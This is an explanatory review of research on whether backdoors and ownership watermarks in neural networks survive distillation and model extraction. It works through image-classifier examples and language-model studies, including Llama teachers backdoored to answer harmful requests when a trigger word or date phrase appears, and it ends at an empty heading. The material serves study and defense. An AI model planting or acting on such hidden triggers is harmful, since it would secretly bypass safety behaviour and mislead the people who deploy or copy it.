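# Backdoors and Watermarks Built to Survive Distillation and Model Extraction

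## What does it mean for a copied model to inherit a backdoor?

A backdoor is a behavior that someone plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Otherwise the model works normally, so testing it on ordinary inputs gives a user no reason to suspect a backdoor. Developers often train a new model to imitate an existing one, and the new model may inherit the backdoor. Most backdoors don't survive this process, but researchers have designed some that do, partly to show what an attacker could do and partly to let a model's owner recognize a stolen copy.

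For an image example, take a classifier that names road signs. It names them correctly, except that it calls any sign with a small colored square on it a speed-limit sign. Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, write the general definition for classifiers as two conditions:

$$\Pr[K(x)=y]\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr[K(x\oplus\eta)=y_t]\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

Here $K$ is the classifier, $x$ an image and $y$ its correct label. The trigger is $\eta$, $\oplus$ stands for whatever operation puts the trigger into the image, and $y_t$ is the label the attacker wants. Both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, so the classifier is nearly always right on clean images and nearly always gives the attacker's label on triggered ones.

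Backdoors in text models work the same way, though there is no single correct label to check the output against. A chat model might refuse requests for harmful instructions as intended but comply when certain words appear in the request. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) focuses mainly on this case. A trigger can also be a topic. One of the older backdoors the paper examines makes a model respond negatively whenever a query mentions a particular company.

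A watermark here is a backdoor that the model's owner plants on purpose. The owner keeps the trigger secret and later sends triggered inputs to a suspected copy. If the model gives the planted answer far more often than chance would predict, the owner has evidence of copying. The owner therefore wants copies to inherit the backdoor, though the same inheritance is a hazard for a user who distills a model downloaded from a stranger.

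### Three ways to copy a model

**Distillation** trains a new model, the student, to match the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. It is a standard and legitimate technique, mostly for getting a small cheap model that keeps much of a large one's ability. The inputs on which the student learns to match the teacher are the fitting data. In its classic form, as Wang and Zhao set it out, training looks for the student parameters $\theta_S$ that minimize the average of two penalties:

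$$\min_{\theta_S}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{P}}\Big[(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{CE}\big(z_S(x),y\big)\;+\;\alpha\,\tau^2\,\mathcal{L}_{KL}\big(p_T^{\tau}(x)\,\|\,p_S^{\tau}(x)\big)\Big]$$

The average is over inputs $x$ with known labels $y$, drawn from a data distribution $\mathcal{P}$. The first penalty, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the correct label, so it shrinks as that probability rises. It does not depend on the teacher. The list $z_S(x)$ contains the student's logits, the raw scores it computes for each class before turning them into probabilities.

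The second penalty trains the student to imitate the teacher. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_i p_{T,i}\log(p_{T,i}/p_{S,i})$, to measure how far the student's probabilities over all classes, $p_S^{\tau}$, are from the teacher's, $p_T^{\tau}$. The divergence is zero only when the two agree on every class. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the teacher's probabilities count relative to the true labels.

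The temperature $\tau$, which is at least 1, flattens both sets of probabilities before the comparison:

$$p_i^{\tau}=\frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

Suppose the teacher is given a photograph of a stop sign and computes logits of 6 for "stop", 3 for "yield" and 0 for "speed limit". At $\tau=1$ the probabilities are about 95%, 5% and 0.2%. At $\tau=3$ they are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The ranking stays the same, but the student gets a much stronger signal about the classes the teacher ranked lower. Flattening the probabilities also shrinks the gradients, and the factor $\tau^2$ compensates for that. The small probabilities matter for backdoors. If planting the backdoor slightly raised the "speed limit" score even on clean photographs, the change would appear in the teacher's full probabilities but not in its top answer.

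At every position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or word fragment). In logit distillation, the student is trained to match all of these probabilities, while in sequence distillation it is trained only on text the teacher generated. Suppose the backdoor has raised the chance of some telltale word from 0.1% to 1% on an ordinary prompt. Logit distillation trains the student on that 1% every time the prompt is used. In sequence distillation, the word appears in only about one in a hundred sampled replies, and never if the teacher always picks its most likely token.

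Logit distillation needs more access to the teacher, though. Someone who downloads the teacher can compute its probabilities, while a customer of a chat service may see only text. Logit distillation is also simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens, so De Muri and colleagues paired an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 teacher with a 3-billion-parameter student from the same family.

**Model extraction** is copying a model without permission. The copier queries somebody else's model and trains another on the answers; the teacher is then called the victim model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes model extraction as systematic probing through legitimate access, followed by distillation, and notes that people often call these "distillation attacks". For language models, this is usually sequence distillation. Copiers especially want the model's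 step-by-step reasoning, which providers tend to summarize before showing it. Google found one campaign that used over 100,000 prompts to try to get its Gemini models to reveal their full reasoning.

An attacker who publishes a backdoored teacher and an owner who watermarks a model both control the teacher but not how the student is trained. Wang and Zhao assume the attacker knows nothing about the student's architecture or training method, only that its training data resembles the attacker's own. De Muri and colleagues assume the attacker can guess which public datasets people will use. A watermark's owner may face a thief who chooses the queries and wants to remove the watermark.

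**Transfer learning** reuses the teacher's weights (the numbers set by training) instead of imitating its outputs. The developer keeps most of the weights and trains the rest, often just the last layer, on a new task. A backdoor in the kept layers is copied too, although it may have no effect if the new task has different labels. In distillation and extraction, the student receives only the teacher's outputs, so it has to learn the backdoor from them.

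### Copying in 2025 and 2026

This was a fairly academic concern until the large AI companies began to report copying on an industrial scale. OpenAI began raising the problem privately soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, and sent Congress a memo about it a year later (Taipei Times, 2026). In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese laboratories. By September, its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. These are the companies' counts of their own traffic, and the evidence for who was responsible can be weaker than the evidence for the counts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*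 (2026) tied parts of an operation first seen in July to people at Moonshot AI, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, pointed out that OpenAI gave no hard evidence for the link. Defenses have improved, and Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence of a 90 to 99 percent cut in the data that distillers harvest. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November, treats copying as a safety problem as well as a property one. The safety worry is also about inheritance, because Anthropic holds that a copy gains the teacher's capabilities without its safeguards. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) recommends that companies subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers, which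 would change what the copy learns. Anthropic says that frontier laboratories also routinely distill their own models into smaller ones for customers, so a backdoor in the large model could also pass to a copy without any theft.

### Telling inheritance from its look-alikes

Papers on backdoors rely on two rates. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behavior appears. The false trigger rate (FTR) is the share of untriggered inputs on which it appears. A high ASR in the student is almost worthless on its own as evidence that the student inherited the backdoor. The four invented students below are all copies of a chat model whose backdoor makes it answer harmful requests, and each has an ASR of 40%.

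| What happened to the student | Student's ASR | Student's FTR | FTR of a clean teacher's student | Never-backdoored model, given the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation wore down its refusals | 40% | 38% | 37% | 5% |
| It learned the behavior without the trigger | 40% | 38% | 4% | 5% |
| The trigger fools any model | 40% | 4% | 4% | 38% |
| It inherited the backdoor | 40% | 4% | 4% | 5% |

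The first test is to compare the student's behavior on inputs with and without the trigger. If the student answers 40% of harmful requests with the trigger and 38% without it, the trigger has almost no effect, and the student doesn't have a working backdoor.

Finding out where the 38% came from still requires another student, trained in the same way on the same fitting data but with a clean teacher. If that student also answers 37% of harmful requests, the distillation itself caused the behavior, not the backdoor. If it answers only 4%, something bad did pass from the teacher, but as a general habit of answering harmful requests. De Muri and colleagues ran this control. Their clean-teacher students had an FTR of about 10%, which rose to about 20% when the fitting data was mathematics problems. An ASR of 20% in a student distilled on mathematics would therefore be no evidence that it inherited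 anything harmful from its teacher.

The last comparison is to test the trigger on a model that nobody backdoored. A universal adversarial perturbation, a single fixed change to an input that fools even clean models, will work on the student whether or not the teacher passed anything on. This has made some of the work on image classifiers hard to interpret. Wang and Zhao therefore require what they call a weak trigger. If a clean classifier already gives the target label to a share $p_0$ of clean images, adding the trigger may raise that share to at most $p_0+\epsilon_t$, where the tolerance $\epsilon_t$ is, for example, 0.1 or less. With ten equally common classes and a tolerance of 0.1, the trigger could raise the share of images that a clean model assigns to the target from 10% to at most 20%. A watermark owner who skips this test may accuse people who copied nothing.

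The strictest control combines the last two comparisons by giving the trigger to the clean teacher's student. Distillation might have made that student more sensitive to the trigger than the model it started from, which a test on an ordinary model would miss. Suppose the trigger raises the rate of the backdoor behavior from 4% to 9% in the clean teacher's student, and from 4% to 40% in the backdoored teacher's student. The increases are 5 and 36 points, so the teacher's backdoor contributed the 31-point difference.

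A small gap in attack success rate (ASR) is weak evidence of inheritance, even with every control in place. De Muri and colleagues tested the older backdoors with 300 harmful requests and had a language model judge the replies. With that many requests and a true rate of 10%, the measured rate would typically be off by nearly two percentage points through chance alone, before counting any mistakes by the judge. The teacher's own ASR also matters, because a student is unlikely to inherit a backdoor that barely worked in the teacher.

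### Two explanations for what passes

Some traits pass to a student because the teacher's answers display them, so a careful user could in principle spot them in the student's training data. De Muri and colleagues distinguish backdoors from these traits. When a user distills on clean data, the complete trigger and the planted behavior almost never appear, so the student would have to learn the backdoor from the teacher's outputs on ordinary inputs. There are two main ideas about when that can happen.

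De Muri and colleagues propose that a backdoor passes from teacher to student when the trigger, or pieces of it, appear often in the data used to train the student. In their account, each appearance shifts the teacher's probabilities slightly toward the planted behavior, and the student learns to copy that shift. A trigger made of rare words gives the student no such shift to copy.

Whether the student inherits a backdoor also depends on entanglement, the degree to which the planted behavior uses the same internal features as the ordinary task. Wang and Zhao suggest that a backdoor coupled to the ordinary task biases the teacher's outputs on clean inputs, and the student can inherit that bias, while a decoupled backdoor leaves those outputs almost unchanged.

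## Why do most backdoors and watermarks disappear when a model is copied?

In distillation, the student's loss depends only on its outputs on its training data. If none of the training inputs contains the trigger, the loss doesn't measure how the student responds to it. A student with the backdoor and one without it get the same loss if they give the same outputs on those inputs.

The student's response to the trigger then depends on how it generalizes and how it behaved before distillation. A chat model that already refuses harmful requests will usually keep refusing them. An image classifier that starts from random weights will usually ignore a colored square on a stop sign, because none of its training images linked the square to a label. A backdoor is an odd behavior that someone chose deliberately, so a student is unlikely to learn it by accident. Formal results on rare triggers make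 this argument more precise.

The argument is incomplete because a backdoor may also leave a trace in the teacher's outputs on ordinary inputs, and a student could learn from that trace.

### A network small enough to check by hand

*Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a watermark that leaves no trace in a model's answers to ordinary inputs. The network takes two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each drawn at random between 0 and 1, and should output 1 when $x_1+x_2$ exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise. The watermark trains it to also output 1 whenever $x_2=-1$, whatever $x_1$ is. Ordinary inputs are never negative, so nobody would trigger the watermark by chance.

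The hidden neurons all use the function $R(z)=\max(0,z)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A sigmoid, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The network's answer is 1 if the result is above one half, which happens exactly when the total is positive. The teacher is

$$\hat y_T=\sigma\big(R(x_1)+2R(x_2)-R(x_2+2)+2-1\big)$$

On ordinary inputs nothing inside an $R$ is negative, so the total simplifies to $x_1+2x_2-(x_2+2)+1=x_1+x_2-1$, which is positive exactly when $x_1+x_2>1$, as the task requires. At $x_2=-1$ the neuron $R(x_2)$ gives 0 and the neuron $R(x_2+2)$ gives 1, so the total is $x_1+0-1+1=x_1$. This is positive, so the teacher outputs 1 and the watermark works.

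Jia and colleagues then trained a copy on ordinary inputs, using the teacher's predictions as labels. They got

$$\hat y_S=\sigma\big(0.96R(x_1)+0.54R(x_2)+0.54R(x_2)-1\big)$$

On ordinary inputs this total is $0.96x_1+1.08x_2-1$, very close to the teacher's. At $x_2=-1$ both neurons that take $x_2$ as input give 0, which leaves $0.96x_1-1$. Its largest value, at $x_1=1$, is $-0.04$, and $\sigma(-0.04)$ is about 0.49. The copy therefore outputs 0 for every $x_1$ and does not reproduce the watermark.

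| Input $(x_1,x_2)$ | Teacher's total | Copy's total | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.8) | 0.30 | 0.34 | Yes, both 1 |
| (0.5, 0.2) | −0.30 | −0.30 | Yes, both 0 |
| (0.5, −1) | 0.50 | −0.52 | No |
| (1, −1) | 1.00 | −0.04 | No |

The neuron that encodes the watermark in the teacher, $R(x_2+2)$, is also active on every ordinary input. The watermark still disappeared in the copy because the rest of the teacher network exactly cancels the neuron's effect on those inputs. The teacher's outputs there are identical to those of a network with no watermark, so a copier could make unlimited ordinary queries and see full probabilities without learning that the watermark exists.

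The copier's training can solve the task with many different weights. Let $w_2$ and $w_3$ be the weights on the two neurons that read $x_2$, where $w_3$ is on the neuron that encodes the watermark in the teacher. If the other parameters stay fixed, apart from constants that have to cancel, any pair with $w_2+w_3=1$ solves the task perfectly. The watermark works for all $x_1$ only if $w_3 \le -1$. The teacher's weights are 2 and $-1$, while the copy's are 0.54 and 0.54. These solutions give the same outputs on ordinary inputs, and training happened to find one without the watermark.

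### What happens in trained networks

Jia and colleagues chose the teacher's weights by hand, so the example proves only that a watermark can vanish this way. To see what training does by itself, they used MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 32 neurons, adding a small mark to some of the images and giving those images a planted label. Then they recorded how often each neuron was active.

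Ordinary and watermarked digits activated different neurons. The watermarked ones also activated fewer, probably because recognizing a fixed mark is easier than recognizing handwriting. A deeper network showed the same pattern. Jia and colleagues concluded that training had roughly divided the network into two parts, one for the task and one for the watermark. Someone who copies the model using only ordinary digits gets answers that depend mostly on the task part.

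When Jia and colleagues copied models watermarked in this ordinary way, the watermark mostly disappeared, as that account predicts. They gave the copier a lot of help, including the teacher's own training inputs to use as queries. On MNIST, the share of watermarked images that got the planted label fell from 99.98% in the teacher to 0.31% in the copy, while accuracy on ordinary digits barely moved, from 99.03% to 98.79%. The watermark rate fell from 98.67% to 3.55% on recordings of spoken words, and from 98.76% to 8.96% on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, with a lot of variation between runs on the latter. All the watermark rates are calculated after subtracting how often a model without the watermark gives the planted label. The results for two harder image sets are much less informative, because the watermark had success rates of only about 20% and 8% in the teachers.

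The two-input network lost its watermark even with a shared neuron, so separate neurons don't explain the loss. Sharing internal parts helps a watermark survive only if the sharing changes the answers that the copier sees. Jia and colleagues later built entangled watermarks to try to make that happen.

### Early work on distillation as an attack

*Effectiveness of Distillation Attack and Countermeasure on Neural Network Watermarking* (Yang, Dang and Chang, 2019) had already found that distillation strips watermarks. It tested distillation on the watermarking methods then in use. Four of these hid the owner's signature in the weights, for example in their signs or last digits. Distillation destroyed all four, because the student is a new network with its own weights.

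Yang and colleagues' more informative test used a watermark in the model's predictions. They generated 1,000 meaningless images, assigned them arbitrary labels and trained the teacher to memorize the pairs. An MNIST teacher recalled all of them. Its students scored between 3% and 4%, on a scale where random guessing scores zero, and students of a teacher with no watermark scored about 2%. The students still classified about 98% of ordinary digits correctly, so distillation removed the watermark with little loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, students' watermark scores ranged from 0% to about 3%.

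The same MNIST watermark survived every other treatment that Yang and colleagues tried. It stayed at 100% after they removed 40% of the weights and retrained the rest, after they rounded the weights, and after they fine-tuned the model on new data. These treatments all start from the teacher's weights, where the memorized pairs are stored. A distilled student starts without those weights and is trained only on the teacher's answers to ordinary images.

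Yang and colleagues also found that a network learned the ordinary images first and memorized the meaningless ones after it had learned the useful general patterns. They inferred that the memorized pairs occupy spare capacity that the main task hardly uses, which is close to what Jia and colleagues later saw in the neurons.

These are old results on small models, and they had exceptions. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (2022) treats distillation as one of its two main attacks because earlier papers had found it effective. But in one test, a baseline watermark stayed above 75% after distillation on the teacher's full probabilities. Another watermark, which the owner verifies by inspecting the weights, stayed at 100%. That would be hard to explain if the student had started with fresh weights, so it probably started from the watermarked model. If so, the test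 is closer to fine-tuning than to the distillation that Yang and colleagues studied.

### When the copier sends unusual inputs

If backdoors disappear because the fitting data contains no inputs they affect, then different fitting data should sometimes carry them over to the copy. There is a hint of this in the two-input network, where the teacher's total at $x_2=-0.5$ is $x_1-0.5$ and the copy's is $0.96x_1-1$. A copier who included such inputs would have trained the copy on part of the watermark, even without trying $x_2=-1$.

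Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, found the same effect in image classifiers. They trained ten CIFAR-10 teachers, each with a different backdoor, and distilled them in four ways. The backdoors did not transfer when distillation used 10,000 clean photographs of the kind the teachers had trained on. The other three methods, designed for use without such photographs, each passed three to eight of the ten backdoors to the student with an attack success rate above 90%.

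Two of those three methods generate artificial images by searching for inputs on which the teacher's and student's outputs differ most. A trigger strongly changes the output of a teacher with a backdoor but not of a student without one, so the search can drift toward images that resemble the trigger. The third method cuts patches out of a single unrelated picture. Nobody put a trigger in those patches, and the method doesn't use the teacher to choose them, but some backdoors still transferred to the student. Hong and colleagues concluded that the teacher's probabilities on such odd inputs can transfer the backdoor by themselves.

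Students trained on clean photographs were not fooled by the same triggers, so the triggers were not simply patterns that fool any classifier. This control is only partial, because training on strange images might make a student easier to fool in general.

### Six backdoors in language models

Before designing their own backdoor for language models, De Muri and colleagues tested whether existing ones survive distillation. They took six Llama 2 models that other researchers had backdoored, five of them from a public benchmark called BackdoorLLM. They distilled each into a clean 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat model, using logit distillation on Alpaca, a popular public set of general instructions. In all six cases, they measured how often the model answered harmful requests. The clean model did so about 1% of the time.

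| Backdoor | Trigger | Teacher FTR | Teacher ASR | Student FTR | Student ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | One rare word | 2.7% | 23.3% | 3.0% | 0.7% |
| MTBA | Any one of several words or phrases | 5.0% | 10.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| CTBA | Several words together | 5.3% | 36.7% | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| Sleeper | A phrase about the date | 4.7% | 21.0% | 3.7% | 5.7% |
| VPI | A chosen topic | 3.3% | 19.3% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
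| RLHF-p | A word at the end of the request | 12.7% | 93.3% | 1.3% | 2.0% |

None of the six students had an ASR above 6%. The trigger didn't raise the rate of harmful answers at all in three of them, and raised it by at most 3 percentage points in the others. With 300 requests per measurement, a rough calculation suggests that chance alone would produce a gap of 3 points or more in at least one of six comparisons about a quarter of the time.

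Five of the six teachers had weak backdoors, with an ASR between about 10% and 37%. The MTBA trigger raised the teacher's rate of harmful answers by only 5.3 points, so a student that inherited half of the effect would show an increase of less than 3 points, too small to detect reliably. The table therefore rules out strong inheritance from these five teachers, but not partial inheritance.

The remaining teacher is much better evidence. Its ASR was 93.3%, but its student's was 2.0%, barely above the student's 1.3% rate without the trigger (FTR). The teacher also answered 12.7% of harmful requests without the trigger, and that behavior didn't transfer either. The student started from a model with safety training, which distillation on Alpaca left mostly intact.

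The trigger words appear in roughly 1% of Alpaca's instructions or in none, so the baseline is consistent with De Muri and colleagues' explanation, which is based on trigger frequency. The baseline doesn't test that explanation, because it never varies the frequency while holding everything else constant. To test it, De Muri and colleagues next built composite triggers out of common words.

### Stronger teachers

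In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) backdoored 18 teacher models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by training them to reply with one fixed refusal whenever a rare string appeared in the request. When the string was present, the teachers gave that refusal 96% to 100% of the time on average. The researchers then distilled the teachers into smaller models using 3,000 ordinary prompts from Dolly, another public set of instructions.

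When none of those prompts contained the trigger, the backdoor didn't pass to the students in any model family. The highest average rate of triggered refusals was 2.4%, in one group of Qwen students. Those students gave the planted refusal slightly more often (2.8%) when the prompt contained an unrelated string of the same length. So a weak teacher isn't needed to explain the loss of a rare trigger. But Sumit and colleagues counted only refusals that began with the exact planted wording.

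In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen and Gemma teachers with a refusal backdoor that worked 98.5% to 100% of the time. The triggers included a made-up word and two arbitrary numbers. The students were trained by sequence distillation on 3,000 Dolly prompts, with no backdoor examples among them. The backdoor did not transfer with these three triggers, as the students refused only 0% to 2.5% of requests, no more than models that had never been distilled.

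A different hidden property did transfer through the same channel. Mansurov and colleagues trained another teacher on questions from ARC-Challenge, a science exam for language models, and had it write only lists of numbers. A small Qwen student trained on those lists scored 56.3% on the exam's held-out questions, against 47.4% for a student trained on number lists from an ordinary teacher. Training on the exam seems to change a teacher's output on almost any prompt, whereas a backdoor with a rare trigger changes little unless the prompt contains the trigger.

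However, the three rare triggers did partly transfer to the students under logit distillation on the same Dolly prompts. The students refused between 6.5% and 46% of triggered requests, 3.5 to 43 percentage points more than without the trigger. The largest effects were in students with the same architecture and size as their Gemma teacher. Mansurov and colleagues ran most conditions only once and compared these students with undistilled models, not with students of a clean teacher, so distillation itself may account for some of the increase.

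Exact matching gave every student an attack success rate of 0%, because the students refused in their own words instead of repeating the planted sentence. Mansurov and colleagues caught these refusals by having a language model judge the replies, which agreed with human labels on 98% of a sample of 50. They found that ignoring case and punctuation when matching didn't help. Sumit and colleagues had used this looser check, so some of their students may have inherited a tendency to refuse that it couldn't detect.

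This doesn't explain why the one strong backdoor that De Muri and colleagues tested left almost no trace in the student, even though they also used logit distillation and a language-model judge. The difference may come from the behavior that was planted. Chat models already refuse some requests, so a slight push from the teacher's probabilities might be enough to make a student refuse more. The same push might not be enough to make a student answer harmful requests, because doing so goes against its own safety training.

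## How do entangled watermarks survive model extraction?

Jia and colleagues designed Entangled Watermark Embedding (EWE) so that a thief could not copy a model's ordinary abilities without also copying its watermark. EWE trains the model to assign watermarked inputs to one chosen class and to represent them in nearly the same way as ordinary inputs from that class. A copy that learns the class from the model's answers should then assign watermarked inputs to it too.

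### Measuring how well two groups mix

Each layer of a network turns an input into a list of numbers, its representation, which can be treated as a point in space. To measure how thoroughly two groups of points mix, Jia and colleagues use the soft nearest neighbor loss (SNNL):

$$\mathrm{SNNL}(X,Y,T)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\;y_j=y_i}e^{-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/T}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/T}}$$

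Here $X$ contains $N$ points and $Y$ lists the group of each. Each exponential is near 1 when its two points are close together and near 0 when they are far apart. The fraction measures how much of a point's total closeness to other points comes from its own group. The temperature $T$ sets how fast closeness falls with distance and is unrelated to the temperature in distillation.

Suppose there are two watermarked points and two ordinary ones, with $T=1$. If the squared distance is 1 within each group and 10 between groups, the numerator for every point is $e^{-1}\approx0.37$. The denominator adds only two terms of $e^{-10}\approx0.00005$, so the fraction is almost 1 and the loss is about 0.0002. If all four points are instead equally far from each other, the fraction is 1/3, because one of each point's three neighbors is from its own group, and the loss is $\ln 3$, about 1.10. The loss rises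 further if points are closer to the other group than to their own.

### Planting the watermark

The owner first chooses a source class and a target class. With handwritten digits, the watermark could make the model read a 3 with a small mark on it as a 5. The source images can also come from a different dataset. A model without the watermark should almost never make the same mistake, so the mark must not make the image look like the target class. Jia and colleagues give the example of a 1 with a horizontal bar near the top, which any digit classifier might read as a 7.

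The owner calculates how strongly each part of the image affects the SNNL and places the mark where the effect is largest. An optional step adjusts the marked images slightly. Some adjustments lower a clean model's confidence in the target class, which protects innocent developers from false accusations, and others raise the SNNL.

Training alternates between ordinary data and the watermark. After a set number of ordinary batches, the model gets one batch that combines watermarked inputs with ordinary inputs from the target class, all with the target label. The ordinary batches use cross-entropy alone. The combined batch uses

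$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{CE}(X,Y)-\kappa\sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathrm{SNNL}\big([X_w^{(l)},X_{c_T}^{(l)}],\,Y',\,T^{(l)}\big)$$

where $X_w^{(l)}$ and $X_{c_T}^{(l)}$ are the representations of the watermarked and target-class inputs at layer $l$, and $Y'$ records which group each belongs to. Cross-entropy teaches the model the planted label. Because of the minus sign, lowering the total loss means raising the SNNL, which mixes the two groups at each layer. Training also adjusts each layer's temperature $T^{(l)}$.

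The weight $\kappa$ controls a trade-off between accuracy and watermark success, the share of watermarked inputs that get the planted label. At values around 10, the model was about as accurate as one without a watermark, and watermark success was about 40%. Much larger values brought success close to 100% but greatly reduced accuracy. The ratio of ordinary to combined batches also matters. On Fashion-MNIST, the watermark did not survive copying when this ratio was above three, and accuracy dropped sharply when it was below one.

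Jia and colleagues checked that the loss works as they intended. In a digit classifier with an ordinary watermark, the marked images formed their own cluster in the last hidden layer. With EWE, the marked images overlapped with images from the target class and activated many of the same neurons.

### The extraction test

EWE was tested against the same simulated thief as the ordinary watermark. The thief had the victim model's training inputs but not their labels. The thief also knew the model's architecture and that the model was watermarked, but not what the trigger was.

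The table again subtracts the rate for a model without the watermark. The ± figures show the variation between runs.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary watermark, copy | EWE, teacher | EWE, copy | Accuracy cost of EWE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.31 ± 0.23% | 99.9 ± 0.11% | 65.68 ± 10.89% | 0.12 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 8.96 ± 8.28% | 87.83 ± 5.86% | 58.1 ± 12.95% | 0.17 |
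| Speech Commands, recurrent | 3.55 ± 1.89% | 96.49 ± 2.18% | 41.65 ± 22.39% | 0.61 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet | 5.68 ± 11.78% | 94.24 ± 5.5% | 24.63 ± 17.99% | 3.31 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 7.83 ± 14.23% | 25.74 ± 8.67% | 18.74 ± 12.3% | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 8.31 ± 15.1% | 67.87 ± 10.97% | 21.55 ± 9.76% | 0.26 |
| Average | 5.77% | 78.68% | 38.39% | 0.81 |

EWE clearly works in the first three rows. The gap on MNIST is 65 points, far more than the variation between runs. The CIFAR-10 result is weak, because the gap is only 11 points, with spreads of 12 and 14. The main problem there was planting the watermark. The teacher gave the planted label only 25.74% of the time, and most of that passed to the copy. The CIFAR-100 comparison has a similar problem, because the ordinary watermark barely worked in its teacher, so extraction could remove little of it.

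The accuracy cost compares EWE with an ordinary watermark, not with having no watermark. Later papers that made the second comparison found higher costs.

### Proving ownership

The owner uses a t-test to check whether a suspected copy gives the planted label to watermarked inputs more often than a model without the watermark would. Jia and colleagues assume that a model without the watermark gives that label as often as random guessing would, which is 10% of the time with ten classes. They often measured much lower rates for such models, so the assumption makes the test less likely to flag a model as a copy.

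Suppose the owner sends 30 watermarked images. A model without the watermark would give the planted label about 3 times, with a standard deviation of about 1.6. A copy with a success rate of 40% would give it about 12 times, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. A copy with the 18.74% rate measured on CIFAR-10 would give it only five or six times, which could easily happen by chance. With 100 images, a model without the watermark would give the planted label about 10 times, with a standard deviation of 3, and the CIFAR-10 copy would give it about 19 times.

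Jia and colleagues calculate that 30 queries are enough for 95% confidence when watermark success is above 23%, and that just under 100 are enough at 18.74%. They use at least 30 because the test assumes that the measured rate is roughly normally distributed. The number of queries needed rises steeply as the copy's watermark success rate approaches chance, which is why ordinary watermarks are often useless after extraction.

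A confidence level of 95% is fairly low for an accusation of theft. If innocent models gave the planted label 10% of the time, the test would wrongly flag about one in twenty of them as stolen. An owner who screens many models would need a stricter threshold and more queries.

### Where entanglement is difficult

Entanglement was harder in ResNets, which add the input of each block of layers to its output, so early features reach later layers with little change. A marked 1 and an ordinary 9 have few features in common, and forcing their representations together can make the network misclassify ordinary images of both digits. Jia and colleagues therefore took the source images for their ResNets from other datasets. This reduced the loss of accuracy, but the Fashion-MNIST ResNet still lost 3.31 points.

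EWE also became less effective as the number of classes grew, perhaps because two arbitrary clusters are harder to merge in a more crowded representation space. On Fashion-MNIST, the watermark survived better when the source and target classes looked alike, but speech recordings showed no clear pattern.

In the test, the thief also had the victim model's training inputs and architecture. Jia and colleagues regard such a thief as a powerful adversary, and these advantages do help it make an accurate copy. But they may also help the watermark survive, because a similar network trained on the same inputs is more likely to develop similar features.

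### Other researchers test EWE

Three later papers compared EWE with their own watermarks on CIFAR-10. *Margin-based Neural Network Watermarking* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) varied the data used to train the stolen copy. *MEA-Defender* (Lv, Ma and colleagues, 2024) copied a ResNet into a different architecture, GoogLeNet. *Class-feature Watermark* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used two extraction methods that select queries from a pool of mostly unrelated images.

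| Test | Teacher | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, same architecture | 25.74% | 18.74% |
| Kim and colleagues, full probabilities | 26.88% | 51.01% |
| Kim and colleagues, top labels only | 26.88% | 36.05% |
| Kim and colleagues, probabilities plus true labels | 26.88% | 1.64% |
| Lv and colleagues, different architecture | 25.74% | 3.37% |
| Xiao and colleagues, two extraction methods | 99.88% | 99.65% and 99.32% |

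Copies of models with the same watermark, trained on the same dataset, give the planted label anywhere from under 2% to over 99% of the time, partly because some researchers planted the watermark more successfully than others. Xiao and colleagues also used a ResNet, but their teacher gave the planted label almost every time, so the architecture did not make the original paper's weak teacher inevitable. On ImageNette, a set of larger photographs, their copies gave the planted label about 60% of the time. Models without the watermark gave it 17.53% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 14.29% on ImageNette, and the table does not subtract these baseline rates.

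The GoogLeNet result supports the suspicion that a matching architecture helps the watermark survive, although the teacher's watermark was weak to begin with. The 1.64% is simpler to explain, because true labels contain no trace of the watermark, and training on them counteracts whatever the student learns of it from the teacher's probabilities. However, a thief with enough correctly labeled data has less reason to steal a model.

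Kim and colleagues' copies gave the planted label almost twice as often as the teacher did, which is strange because a watermark would not normally get stronger just by being inherited. Part of the 51% may come from how these copies classify unfamiliar images in general. Testing the same images on copies of a teacher without the watermark would measure that part.

### Building watermarks from ordinary images

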